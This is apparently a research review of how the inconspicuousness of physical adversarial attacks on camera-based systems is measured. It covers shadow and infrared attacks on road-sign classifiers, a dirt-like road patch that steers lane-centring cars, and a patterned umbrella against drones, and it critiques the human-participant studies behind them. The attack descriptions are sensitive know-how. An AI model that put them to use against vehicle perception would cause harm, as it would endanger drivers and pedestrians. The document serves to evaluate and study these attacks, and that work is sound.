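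A style term is a looser version of the same idea. The pattern has to share a picture's colours and textures, as in *Adversarial Camouflage*, but doesn't have to stay close to it pixel by pixel. This lets the designer make large changes while keeping, say, the general look of rust. It assumes that people judge a surface mainly by its texture. That may hold for a rusty patch on an old sign, but rust on a new sign could prompt a road worker to look more closely.

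Other designers draw their patterns from a generative model, a network trained on many pictures to turn a list of numbers into a new picture. They keep the network fixed and search for a list of numbers whose picture fools the detector. They argue that the resulting pictures will look realistic because the network has learned to produce realistic pictures. But generative models sometimes produce distorted pictures, especially from unusual inputs, and a search for the most harmful picture may lead towards those inputs.

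How natural a patch looks can vary a good deal even within one method. *Patch of Invisibility* had 40 people judge nine patches, three from each of three methods. The scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and at least one method's best and worst patches were 75 or more points apart. One natural-looking example in a paper may therefore not be typical of its method.

### Shadows and infrared light

Some attackers change the light that reaches the camera instead of altering the object. This can avoid a visible sticker on the object, but it may give people something else to see. For example, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object in view. The paper calls the sticker "inconspicuous to the camera viewer", which refers to someone looking at the camera's pictures, but people near the camera might spot it immediately.

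Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used shadows to make what they call a "naturalistic and stealthy" attack on road-sign classifiers. Their program searches for a triangle on the sign that causes an error when darkened. To make the darkness realistic, they measured 400 photographs of real shadows and found that shadowed areas were on average 43% as light as their surroundings. They also show simulated shadows next to real ones. The measurement makes it more credible that real shadows will affect a classifier in the same way as simulated ones, but it doesn't show what a driver would think of a dark triangle on a speed-limit sign.

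Zhong and colleagues used only triangles because they thought shadows with more edges would look unnatural. This weakened the attack somewhat, as nine-sided shadows fooled one classifier 98% of the time and triangles 91%. They did not ask people whether triangles looked more natural, and it is doubtful that they do. The shadow of a tree branch has far more than nine edges, and people might find a single crisp triangle stranger.

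A shadow also needs an object to cast it. In the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues blocked the sun with a piece of cardboard, and the classifier misread a 25 mph sign in all 220 frames of a video. Indoors, they used a torch in a dark stairwell. They also simulated a board fixed one metre in front of a sign. As the sun moved, the board's shadow would cause errors at about 8:30 each morning, lasting from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The shadow would be harmless for the rest of the day, but the board would stay in place, where passers-by might wonder about it.

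Papers on infrared attacks have a firmer basis for calling them inconspicuous, because people cannot see infrared light. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), typical camera sensors respond to wavelengths from 780 to 1,000 nanometres, while human vision ends at about 760. The camera records this light as red, purple or magenta. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that carmakers often leave the filter out because it adds cost and reduces visibility in the dark. Without the filter, a car's camera can detect a pattern on a sign that the driver cannot see.

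Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at road signs in *Invisible Reflections*, which reports success rates across four cameras of up to 100% indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle. Their slides show what the "human eye" would see using a picture from an ordinary camera fitted with an infrared filter. This is a sensible way to illustrate the physics, but the camera only approximates human vision. Human sensitivity fades gradually with wavelength, so someone looking straight at a powerful source just beyond the usual limit may see a dull red glow, though a driver looking at the sign probably would not.

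*Invisible Mask* (2018) makes an even broader claim, describing its attack on face recognition as "totally unobservable by nearby people" because the light is invisible and the device is small. The device's size matters as much as the light's invisibility, since all of these attacks need equipment.

| Attack | What the camera records | Equipment at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A dark triangle, which people can also see | Cardboard, or a torch in poor light |
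| *Invisible Mask* | Infrared light on the face | Small emitters worn by the attacker |
| Sato and colleagues | Infrared laser light reflected from the sign | An infrared laser |
| Zimmer and colleagues | An infrared pattern projected onto the sign | A box of about 10 × 10 × 20 cm |

Zimmer and colleagues write that their box, which holds an infrared torch and a printed film, can be "easily concealed behind bushes or junction boxes". That may often be true, but the box needs a clear line to the sign, and some streets may have no cover in the right place. Someone also has to install the box, which Zimmer and colleagues estimate takes tens of seconds. A claim that covers only the light on the sign therefore leaves out the box and its installation, the parts of the attack that a passer-by is most likely to see. Sharif and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about another team's glasses, which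 used infrared lights to defeat face detection and which they judged "neither inconspicuous nor deniable".

Their definition also covers people watching the camera feed, where an infrared pattern appears as a coloured mark, just as the software receives it. This hardly matters in a car, since drivers seldom watch the feed from the camera that reads road signs. It could matter a great deal at a guarded building, where a face lit up in purple on a monitor might attract more attention than a pair of patterned glasses, even though nobody in the lobby sees anything unusual.

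Researchers also call competing attacks conspicuous, often with as little evidence as they give for the stealth of their own. Zhong and colleagues reject laser beams and projected patterns as artificial and easily noticed, and offer shadows as the natural alternative. Zimmer and colleagues write that attacks posing as shadows, snow, stickers or weathering are "often easy to spot". Each description may fit some signs and some observers. A blind test in which a few dozen people looked at both kinds of sign would be better evidence than either description.

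## What have studies with human participants measured?

Several teams have run tests like that, nearly always online. They recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, two websites where people do short tasks for pay, and show them pictures or a video. Some participants sorted pictures into real and fake, others rated how natural something looked, and a few said what they had noticed or what they would do as a driver. Only this last group's answers bear directly on the chain from noticing to suspicion to action, because someone who is asked to rate a picture has already noticed it.

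### Real or fake?

In their later eyeglass study, Sharif and colleagues used a generative model trained on real eyeglass designs to produce patterns that were meant to fool a face-recognition network and still look like real designs. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, aged 18 to 73 (median 29), and said the study was for developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 30 pairs of glasses in random order, 15 with real designs and 15 with adversarial ones, and labelled each pair as real or algorithmically generated. All the glasses had the same shape and differed only in colouring. The study took three minutes on average, so participants spent an average of about six seconds or less on each pair.

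| Eyeglass designs | Labelled "real" |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New method, digital attacks | 49% |
| New method, physical attacks | 45% |
| 2016 method, physical attacks | 34% |
| 2016 method, digital attacks | 31% |

The real designs are a benign control. People called them real only 61% of the time, probably in part because the pictures were flat and not photorealistic, so a score of 45% is better than it first seems. Sharif and colleagues therefore counted adversarial glasses as inconspicuous if people called them real about as often as they did the real designs. As a group, the new glasses fell short of that standard. They scored 47%, and the odds of a "real" label were 1.71 times as high for the real designs, a statistically significant difference. But the new glasses clearly did better than the 2016 glasses.

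Sharif and colleagues also point out that, among the new glasses, the top 26% of the digital designs and the top 14% of the physical ones were called real at least 60% of the time, as were the top half of the real designs. This is a fair point, since an attacker needs only one convincing pair. However, some designs will have reached the top by luck, and the most convincing pair may not be the one that fools the network best. To make glasses for their physical tests, Sharif and colleagues sampled 48 patterns for each attack and kept the most effective one.

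None of the participants saw the glasses on a face. The participants also knew that some of the patterns came from an algorithm, which a guard at a door would have no reason to consider. A guard who did think a pair looked computer-designed might not care. The study is therefore good evidence about naturalness, but it doesn't estimate P(suspect given notice).

A sorting task can also test whether people can see an alteration. For *IAP*, which tries to make patches invisible, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered versions of the same image, side by side. Of these participants, 82% already knew about adversarial examples. For each pair, they could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the new method and in 94.5% of those made with an older one.

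The 4.2% depends on the answers offered, because someone who saw a faint difference but wasn't sure could choose "both look clean". If they had had to choose left or right, they would have scored about 50% by guessing. The low figure therefore shows that people seldom felt confident enough to say an image didn't look clean, but it doesn't show that they could see no difference.

### How natural does it look?

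The 81% score for disguised patterns in *Adversarial Camouflage* came from people on Mechanical Turk, who saw altered photographs of objects such as backpacks, mailboxes and cannons, one at a time and in random order. Ordinary adversarial patches scored 19%, and images with faint digital changes of at most 16 steps out of 255 scored 77%. The researchers concluded that their patterns, which had no size limit, were as stealthy as the faint changes.

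That holds only on a screen. In one physical test, the faint method needed changes of 128 steps to fool the classifier, and in another it failed even at that strength. The participants did not rate photographs of the printed attacks.

They did not rate any untouched photographs either, so it is hard to know how good 81% is. The disguise was nearly perfect if people would call 82% of ordinary photographs natural, but it raised doubts about one time in six if they would call 98% of them natural.

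The paper gives margins of about ±1.5 points for the two higher scores. These match the standard errors for 1,953 independent answers, but each participant gave about 15 of those answers, and someone who readily answers "natural" will do so repeatedly. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the 3.4-point gap between the disguised patterns and the faint changes could easily be chance. The gap between the disguised patterns and the ordinary patches, at more than 60 points, is too large to be chance.

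The results for *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* are harder to interpret. Its 106 participants, also from a crowdsourcing site, saw computer-generated pictures of a car painted with different camouflages and scored the naturalness of each from 1 to 10. The paper reports 60% for its own camouflage and 40 to 43% for three earlier ones, and describes the 60% as the share of participants who found the camouflage natural-looking. It does not explain how it converted the scores into percentages. The 60% might be the proportion who gave more than some cut-off score, or an average of about 6 out of 10. An average of 6 could mean that everyone scored the car near 6, or that half gave it a 10 and half a 2.

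The study included no plain car for comparison. Its ranking may also not be stable. MeshAdv finished 17 points behind in this study but came first among five attacks when Li and colleagues later collected their own ratings of simulated cars.

Participants also chose what each camouflage showed from eight answers, including "I cannot tell what it is". About 50% chose correctly for the new camouflage, compared with 37% and 27% for two of the older ones. The researchers left out the fourth camouflage because it depicted nothing in particular, so the question was apparently about the picture on the car, not the car itself. A smiling face on a car door may be easy to recognise because it stands out, yet the researchers present a high score as a success. Neither question measured how much attention the camouflage drew, although it was meant to go unnoticed.

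In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, 32 participants, aged 23 to 35 and three-quarters of them men, each rated ten groups of images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Every group contained a real sign, an artificially worn one, and signs attacked with a laser and with a shadow. The reported p-value was very small, so the differences between the methods were very unlikely to be chance, which makes their ranking believable. Worn and real signs got close ratings, but this doesn't prove that they look equally real, because 32 people may be too few to detect a small difference.

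Ma and colleagues chose their question about daily life because they thought that asking whether an image looked adversarial or malicious might bias people's answers. They were probably right, since people who hear the word "malicious" start looking for malice. For DiffSign, 41% said yes to the question about daily life. Ma and colleagues attribute this to elements such as pandas, which they think make the images resemble street art.

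For their other question, whether an image contained a real sign, they included a genuine stop sign, and 90% of participants accepted it. They report no such control for the daily-life question, so the 41% can be compared with the 12 to 18% for three older attacks, but not with the score of a genuine sign or a harmless mural. Many people might say no to a real picture of a panda on a signpost.

### What would people notice or do?

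Asking participants what they would do gets closer to what an attacker cares about. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on lane-centring software, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The attack uses a road patch 5.4 metres wide and at least 24 metres long, whose pale stains look like dirt and make the software steer the car out of its lane. The driver is the crucial observer because she can stop the attack by taking the wheel.

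Sato and colleagues recruited 100 people with driving experience through Mechanical Turk, of whom 79% had used at least one lane-centring system. They told participants that the survey was about drivers' decisions on different road surfaces, without mentioning security. After an introduction with demonstration videos, participants imagined that the software was steering and looked at still frames from the driver's position, at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the attack would succeed. For each frame, participants said whether they would take over to avoid danger. The researchers also showed them a plain patch without the stains as a benign control.

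The study tested three strengths of staining. With the heaviest, fewer than 20% of participants would have taken over at 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. The share was still below 25% at 1 second, just before the car would begin to swerve. With the two fainter stains, fewer than 15% would have taken over at 2.5 seconds, about the same as for the plain patch.

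Judging by the responses to the plain patch, most of the 15% seems to reflect a dislike of road patches in general rather than suspicion of the stains. The study could still have missed a small effect of the stains. With 100 participants, a share of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 23%, although the comparison between patches is somewhat more precise than that because the same people judged both.

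This study directly estimates P(action) in the chain for one observer, the driver, and one kind of action, taking over. It can't distinguish drivers who would miss the stains from those who would see them and carry on. It also counts drivers who would take over because they distrust the surface, even if they don't suspect an attack. Counting them is reasonable for the attacker's purpose, since taking over stops the attack whatever the driver's reason.

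Sato and colleagues expect real drivers to take over less often. They note that patches on a highway are farther away and harder to see than those in the study, which used a local road, and that digitally inserted patches may look less natural than printed ones. However, they accepted only people who said they would leave the software in control on the unaltered road. This removed careless answers and suited an attack on people who like the software, but it also removed the most cautious drivers. It is also easier to say that one would not take over when sitting at a desk than when driving at 70 miles an hour.

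They also use the answers as evidence about pedestrians, because the last frame shows the patch from about 7 metres, roughly how far away a pedestrian might be. This evidence is much weaker, because a driver can find a stain odd and keep going, while a pedestrian has time to stop, look more closely and report it.

A more recent attack on the same kind of software is meant to escape drivers' notice. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a roadside canopy with openings that let sunlight through, casting bright stripes that the software mistakes for lane markings. In simulated driving, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the pattern, a result about P(notice) that a naturalness rating cannot provide.

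It is a rate for one person, however, and a road has many users. If each driver has the same 16.4% chance of detecting the stripes and they do so independently, the chance that at least one of ten drivers detects them is

1 − 0.836¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Most of those who noticed might do nothing about it.

*FlyTrap* (2025) comes closest to following the chain step by step. It describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes a camera drone fly too close to the person it is tracking, who can then catch it or knock it down. The researchers recruited 200 US participants through Prolific, first showed them a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd when it wasn't raining, and then asked whether they had noticed this person. 116 (58%) had not, 65 had noticed but paid little attention, and 19 had paid special attention. When asked directly, 79% said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not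 abnormal.

Participants then compared the adversarial umbrella with eight ordinary, commercially sold ones. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, tying it for third place. Ten people (5%) chose it as the most suspicious, though another passage in the paper gives 5.9%. Three thought it could be used for something illegal, but most of those who suspected it simply found the pattern unusual.

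The paper concludes that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious, but participants were asked which of the nine umbrellas was the most suspicious, if any. Someone who named another umbrella might have had doubts about this one too. Comparing it with the ordinary umbrellas is more informative. The paper reports that 26.7% of participants found none of the umbrellas suspicious, so if everyone else named one, each umbrella was named by about 8% of participants on average. The adversarial umbrella was named slightly less often, by about 5%.

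The study also tested an easier situation than the attack creates. The attacker has to aim the umbrella at the drone, because the pattern loses much of its effect when it is 30 degrees off. The researchers also found that crouching to hide the whole body behind the umbrella can help, but bystanders may well stare at someone doing this even if they would ignore a person carrying an umbrella in a crowd. The drone's operator also has a reason to look closely if the drone suddenly descends towards its target.

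### Can the results be compared?

The table sets eight of these studies side by side. The last column gives the part of stealth that each question mainly concerns.

| Study | Participants and material | Question | Result for the artifact | Harmless comparison | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 301; pictures of glasses | Real or generated? | 47% "real" | Real designs, 61% | Naturalness |
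| *Adversarial Camouflage* | 130; altered photographs | Natural and realistic? | 81% yes | None | Naturalness |
| *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* | 106; simulated cars | How natural, from 1 to 10? | 60%, basis unclear | None | Naturalness |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | 32; images of signs | How realistic, from 1 to 5? | Close to real signs | Real signs | Naturalness |
| Ma and colleagues | 121; images of sign-like objects | Likely in daily life? | 41% yes | None for this question | Naturalness |
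| *IAP* | 28; pairs of images | Which one is adversarial? | 4% correct | Clean image in each pair | Visibility |
| Sato and colleagues | 100; frames from a driver's position | Would you take over? | Under 20% at 2.5 seconds, heaviest stains | Plain patch, under 15% | Action |
| *FlyTrap* | 200; a video and nine umbrellas | Which is most suspicious? | 5% chose it | Eight ordinary umbrellas | Suspicion |

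These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the artifacts. A high number favours the attacker in some rows and a low number in others. Converting them so that higher always favours the attacker would give the umbrella 95% and the eyeglasses 47%, but the two were scored differently. The umbrella lost a point only when someone picked it over eight others, while a pair of glasses lost a point whenever someone called it generated. The glasses could hardly have reached the 81% scored by the disguised patterns, because even real designs scored only 61%.

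Dividing each score by its control does not solve this problem, because three of the five naturalness studies have no control and the other two used very different ones. For the eyeglasses, the division gives 47/61, or 77%, but the control was a flat picture of real glasses, which is less convincing as the real thing than a picture of a real road sign.

The same participants can give different answers about the same object when the question is worded differently. For example, more than twice as many people chose the adversarial umbrella when asked what was most eye-catching as when asked what was most suspicious.

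The other objects participants see can also affect their judgments. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, the disguised patterns appeared among garish patches, which may have made them look good by comparison. Sharif and colleagues mixed their adversarial glasses with real designs, which probably made odd patterns easier to spot. Repetition can also affect answers. Participants in *IAP* occasionally answered that both images were adversarial, which the paper attributes to suspicion that built up over many comparisons. In the street, most people would see the artifact once, without seeing a series of similar objects first.

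Rankings within a single study are safer, because the same people answered the same question about every artifact. It is quite likely that the new eyeglasses look more ordinary than the 2016 ones, and that heavy stains worry drivers more than faint ones. However, five of the eight studies mainly concern naturalness. It is still mostly a guess how much a gain in naturalness reduces suspicion, and whether it changes what people do.

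### Why do researchers use online studies?

Studies that show participants images are cheap and easy to control. Sharif and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, or about $450 for 301 people before fees. Every participant can see the same images in a random order without knowing which method produced each one, whereas at a real roadside the light, traffic and distance would differ from one person to the next.

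*How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a standard online test for altered images. It defends the use of Prolific by arguing that the service provides better data than others and can select participants without revealing the entry requirements, which makes it harder for people to lie to get into a study. The test takes 13 minutes and excludes people who report that they are colour-blind or not fluent in English. Before the main part begins, it also tests participants' colour vision and checks that they can recognise a modified image.

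Such checks are necessary. *SCOOTER* (2025), a similar framework, reports that surprisingly many people failed its colour-vision test even though all had said they were not colour-blind. Many had overlooked the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests that some were not paying attention.

Careless answers are a particular problem for claims that an artifact looks as natural as a harmless object, because they shrink the measured difference between the two and so favor the designer's claim. Suppose that attentive people call the harmless object natural 90% of the time and the artifact 50% of the time. If a fifth of the participants answer at random, the scores become 82% and 50%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32.

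*SCOOTER* also acknowledges that researchers who run studies online have little control over where people take part or what screens they use. Its participants had a median age of 29, compared with 40 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and South Africans were overrepresented. This may not matter much for a study of faint changes to photographs, but it could for a study of road signs, because someone who has never driven in a country is a poor judge of whether its signs look odd.

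Safety is a better argument than cost, at least for attacks on cars, because a patch could steer unsuspecting motorists into a barrier. Sato and colleagues had no access to a private test site and could not ethically or legally test their patch on a public road, so they tested the camera on a miniature paper road and asked drivers to imagine encountering the patch on a real one. *FlyTrap* likewise notes that its online participants faced no physical or psychological risk. The safety argument is much weaker for eyeglasses or an umbrella, which a researcher could wear or carry past strangers without endangering anyone.

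## How can a study test whether people notice an artifact?

A study that tests whether people notice an artifact has to find out what they saw without first pointing it out to them. Papers on road signs tend to predict what drivers will notice instead of testing it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) states that tampering with a sign's number or arrow creates anomalies "immediately apparent to attentive drivers", and *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states that drivers can often detect stickers or projected light. Both may be right about drivers who study the sign, but it is less clear how many drivers do. Asking people whether a picture of the sign looks natural won't show how many.

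### What a question gives away

People who are asked whether an object looks natural learn where to look and that something there may be wrong. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) presents a traffic cone shaped to evade detection by a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner. In its user study, 105 people with driving experience viewed road scenes and said whether the red traffic object was a valid traffic cone. The study was careful in other ways, using harmless cones for comparison and showing cones both near and far. But the researchers had chosen scenes with no other red object, so the question directed every participant to the cone.

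*FlyTrap* asked its opening question only after the video, which was better than asking beforehand, but the question still named the object: "do you notice a person holding an umbrella?" Some people will say yes because they feel they should have noticed. A second group watching the same crowd without an umbrella would have shown how many people do this.

An incidental task avoids much of this. Participants do something else, the artifact appears while they are doing it, and the questions come afterwards, from general to specific. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, asked 228 people, almost all of them students, to watch a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for 5 seconds. The participants wrote down their counts and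 then answered four surprise questions:

1. Had they noticed anything unusual?
2. Had they noticed anything other than the six players?
3. Had they seen anyone else appear?
4. Had they seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen?

Anyone who said yes had to give details. The researchers discarded data from 36 people, most of whom already knew of such experiments or had lost count. Of the remaining 192, 54% had noticed the intruder. Only one person who said no to the first question reported the intruder when asked a later one.

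The general question worked well in Simons and Chabris's study because everyone who sees a gorilla at a ball game considers it unusual. But a driver may see a sticker and not think it worth mentioning, so a study of artifacts needs the specific questions more than theirs did. It also needs to guard against false yeses, for example by asking participants to describe what they saw and including a group that saw no artifact.

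Another protection is to make people choose between two options. Simons and Chabris describe an earlier experiment in which Neisser and Rooney stopped a similar video and asked participants which of two pictures they had just seen, one of the umbrella woman or one of a boy with a soda can. If a share k saw her and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2, so 65% correct would mean that 30% saw her. After correcting for guessing, Neisser and Rooney estimated that 30% had seen her.

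People who don't report an object may have noticed it and then forgotten it. Becklen and Cervone, whose work Simons and Chabris also review, tested this by ending the video as soon as the umbrella woman had left. The noticing rate was 33%, against 35% when the video ran on. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, described evidence that people can have some awareness of an object they don't knowingly see. Such awareness is unlikely to make anyone report a sticker, but it is a reason to include a forced-choice question.

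Security researchers have also used incidental tasks. For *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), researchers recruited 1,200 people online to program a pacemaker through a computer interface. While they worked, software altered the interface in one of 12 ways, with 100 people assigned to each. Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants thought they had programmed the pacemaker correctly and invited comments on the task, without mentioning an attack. Only 987 people finished. If some of the others quit because the interface was behaving strangely, the results would understate how many people noticed, so researchers should also count those who quit.

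The canopy study from the previous section falls between an incidental task and a search. According to *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, its 60 participants believed they were evaluating driving videos in different weather. They pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal and again when it seemed over, and the researchers excluded anyone who had guessed the purpose. The key presses show exactly when people noticed something, which participants could not recall exactly afterward. But people told to report abnormal events are watching for them, so they resemble a diligent supervisor of an automated car more than a distracted driver.

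### Searching and choosing

In a search task, participants know that some scenes contain an artifact and try to find it. This measures whether the artifact is perceptible, and it suits studies of observers such as a sign inspector or an investigator replaying footage. Some scenes must be untouched, and participants should have to point to what they found. Otherwise, a person who answers "yes" every time will get a perfect score.

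In a more sensitive test, called a forced choice, participants see the artifact and a benign control, such as an ordinary sticker of the same size, and must say which one is the artifact. Without the "both look clean" option that *IAP* offered, even a faint hunch raises the score above the 50% expected from guessing.

This makes forced choice very sensitive, perhaps too sensitive for some purposes. People might correctly pick out the adversarial sticker 80% of the time when it is next to a shop-bought one, even if none of them would pay attention to it on a lamp post.

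### Telling alertness from readiness to say yes

Participants differ in how readily they call something odd. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from their ability to tell artifacts from controls. It assumes that each look at an object produces an impression of oddness whose strength varies randomly, following a bell curve. Artifacts produce stronger impressions than controls on average, but the two curves overlap. A participant flags an object when the impression passes their threshold, called the criterion.

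Flagging an artifact is a hit, and flagging a control is a false alarm. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people flag artifacts and controls equally often, d′ is 0, whether they flag 5% or 95% of each.

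Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of participants flag artifact A and 40% flag its control. In another study, 40% flag artifact B and 5% flag its control. Then:

d′ for A = z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

d′ for B = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39

People flag B much less often than A, yet they can tell B from its control more easily. The participants in A's study were readier to flag things. If B's participants had been ready enough to flag 40% of the controls, the theory predicts they would have flagged B 87% of the time, compared with 70% for A. In a forced choice, participants would correctly pick out B about 84% of the time and A about 71%.

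This conclusion depends on the controls. Perhaps A's participants were not too quick to report an artifact, and the control for A was itself a strange-looking sticker. Then the low d′ means only that A looks about as strange as that sticker. Showing A, B and one common control to the same kind of participants would distinguish these explanations. An attacker may also care less about d′ than about the raw detection rate, since a guard who stops 70% of people wearing A is a problem even if he also stops 40% of people in ordinary shirts.

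### From gorillas to streets

Researchers can't assume that a noticing rate from one inattentional-blindness experiment will hold in another setting. Simons and Chabris varied the video, the intruder, the team that people watched and the difficulty of the counting, which made 16 combinations with 12 people each. The share who noticed the intruder ranged from 8% to 100% across these combinations. When people had to count bounced and thrown passes separately, 45% noticed the intruder, compared with 64% when they kept a single count. Of the people watching the team in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those watching the team in white.

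A driver looking for the speed limit may be more likely to notice a sticker on the speed-limit sign than one on a nearby wall, particularly if the sticker has the sign's colours. Someone waiting for a bus has little to do and may notice more. Simons and Chabris report that in earlier experiments, people who just watched the screen always noticed the woman with the umbrella. A hard counting task could make almost any artifact look stealthy, so a study's task should be about as demanding as what the observer really does.

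Drivers can miss important things even when they are looking for danger. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at each road photograph for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten percent of participants did not report seeing a child running towards the road. More than half missed an adult or a child standing close to the road, although a child matters far more to a driver than a sticker does.

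Guards at a checkpoint, unlike people on a street, are searching, though usually for something else. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for suspicious nodules in a stack of lung scans, several of which had a picture of a gorilla inserted. Only four radiologists noticed it. With so few participants, the true share who would notice could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%, still clearly a minority. A guard looking for knives may overlook a patterned shirt for the same reason.

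### When the target is rare

Even a guard who looks for artifacts will rarely encounter one. In the luggage-screening experiment mentioned earlier (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed many more targets when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with pictures of everyday objects, asking people whether each picture contained a tool. These are the averages for ten of their participants, with the d′ calculated from them.

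| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

As tools became rarer, misses tripled but sensitivity (d′) barely changed. People became more reluctant to say they saw a tool (a stricter criterion), and their false alarms fell too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion and no reliable effect on sensitivity, though there were signs that small studies exaggerate the former.

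If half the pictures in a study contain an artifact, the hit rate will probably be higher than it would be in the real world, where artifacts are rare. The study's d′ should transfer better. Researchers can also make artifacts rare in the study itself, but if only 2% of the pictures contain one, a participant has to look at 1,000 pictures to see 20 artifacts.

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of the misses were slips of the finger. When another ten participants could correct their previous answer, they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools. However, Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether they had to act at once to avoid a crash. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. Drivers missed more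 hazards when they were rare, even when they could correct their answers, except perhaps for the most dangerous quarter of hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the problem stubborn and notes that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

People seem to miss even rarer targets more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches in a game that imitates airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

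Real observers could do worse than these participants, who all knew what they were looking for, because a guard may never have heard of adversarial patches. But in many of the experiments, participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this makes the shift towards "no" larger. Guards seldom get such feedback, so their shift could be smaller. It is therefore uncertain how far rarity alone would reduce the detection of artifacts at a real checkpoint.

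### How big does it look, and for how long?

A sticker's effect on an observer depends on how much of her view it fills. Vision scientists express this as a visual angle. For an object of width s at distance d:

θ = 2 × arctan(s / 2d)

A 10 cm sticker at 20 metres spans 0.29 degrees, a little over half the width of the full moon. A car at 50 km/h covers those 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. The table also gives how wide the sticker should appear on a monitor 60 cm from the participant's eyes.

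| Distance | Visual angle of a 10 cm sticker | Width on the monitor | Time to reach it at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.14° | 1.5 mm | 2.9 s |
| 20 m | 0.29° | 3 mm | 1.4 s |
| 10 m | 0.57° | 6 mm | 0.7 s |
| 2 m | 2.9° | 30 mm | 0.1 s |

A close-up photograph can make an artifact seem far more noticeable than it would be from a car. If the sticker is 6 cm wide in the photograph, the participant sees it as someone standing a metre away would. It looks 20 times as wide to her as it would to a driver 20 metres from the sign, and she can look for as long as she likes.

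Photographs can also make an artifact harder to notice than it would be on the road. If a close-up shows only the sign, the participant can't see that every other sign on the street is clean. A still picture won't show glossy paper glinting as the car approaches, or a corner peeling off. Shrinking the photograph to the right size also loses detail, because the sticker is then 3 mm wide on the screen, or only about 12 pixels on a typical monitor. A person with good eyesight can make out details of about a sixtieth of a degree, which is 17 details across the same sticker, so she would see a slightly sharper pattern on the road than the monitor can show. Some observers do see the sign up close, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, who may stand two metres from it for a minute.

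Short exposures also make it harder to time people's answers. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people watching driving videos took 1.67 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, even when a sound accompanied it. A driver who first notices a sticker on a sign at 20 metres may therefore pass the sign before she can press a key. Researchers who log key presses should keep counting them for a few seconds after the sign has gone.

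### How many participants are enough?

Suppose 30 people drive past an artifact in a simulator and none notices it. If the true noticing rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence the true rate could still be nearly 10%, which could mean several people an hour on a busy road. When no participant notices the artifact, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, a study needs 59 participants, none of whom notice the artifact, and to rule out 1% it needs 299.

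Comparing groups requires even more people. If 5% of observers notice the benign control and 15% notice the artifact, a study needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the gap between artifacts A and B above would be only about two standard errors, barely enough to reach significance.

d′ also can't be calculated from a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. For 0 out of 30, that gives 1.7%.

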